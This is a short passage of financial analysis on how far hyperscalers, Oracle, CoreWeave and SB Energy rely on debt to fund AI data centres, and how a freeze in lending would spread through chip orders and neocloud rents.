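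Companies differ most in how much they rely on new borrowing. If lenders refused all new AI debt for a year, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could cut their spending to match their operating cash flow. Oracle would have to slow construction, sell more shares or ask customers for larger prepayments, because its cash would last only until about mid-2027. CoreWeave says it has the money to fulfill its existing contracts through 2027, but it could not sign many new ones. SB Energy could not build most of what it has promised.

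These companies also depend on each other. If the hyperscalers cut spending to match their cash, they would order fewer chips from Nvidia and rent less from neoclouds, whose lenders count on that rent. Microsoft and Meta, unlike the telecom companies' customers, can absorb such a shock. But they would be protecting their own shareholders, and they have no obligation to keep expanding so that a neocloud can refinance its debt.
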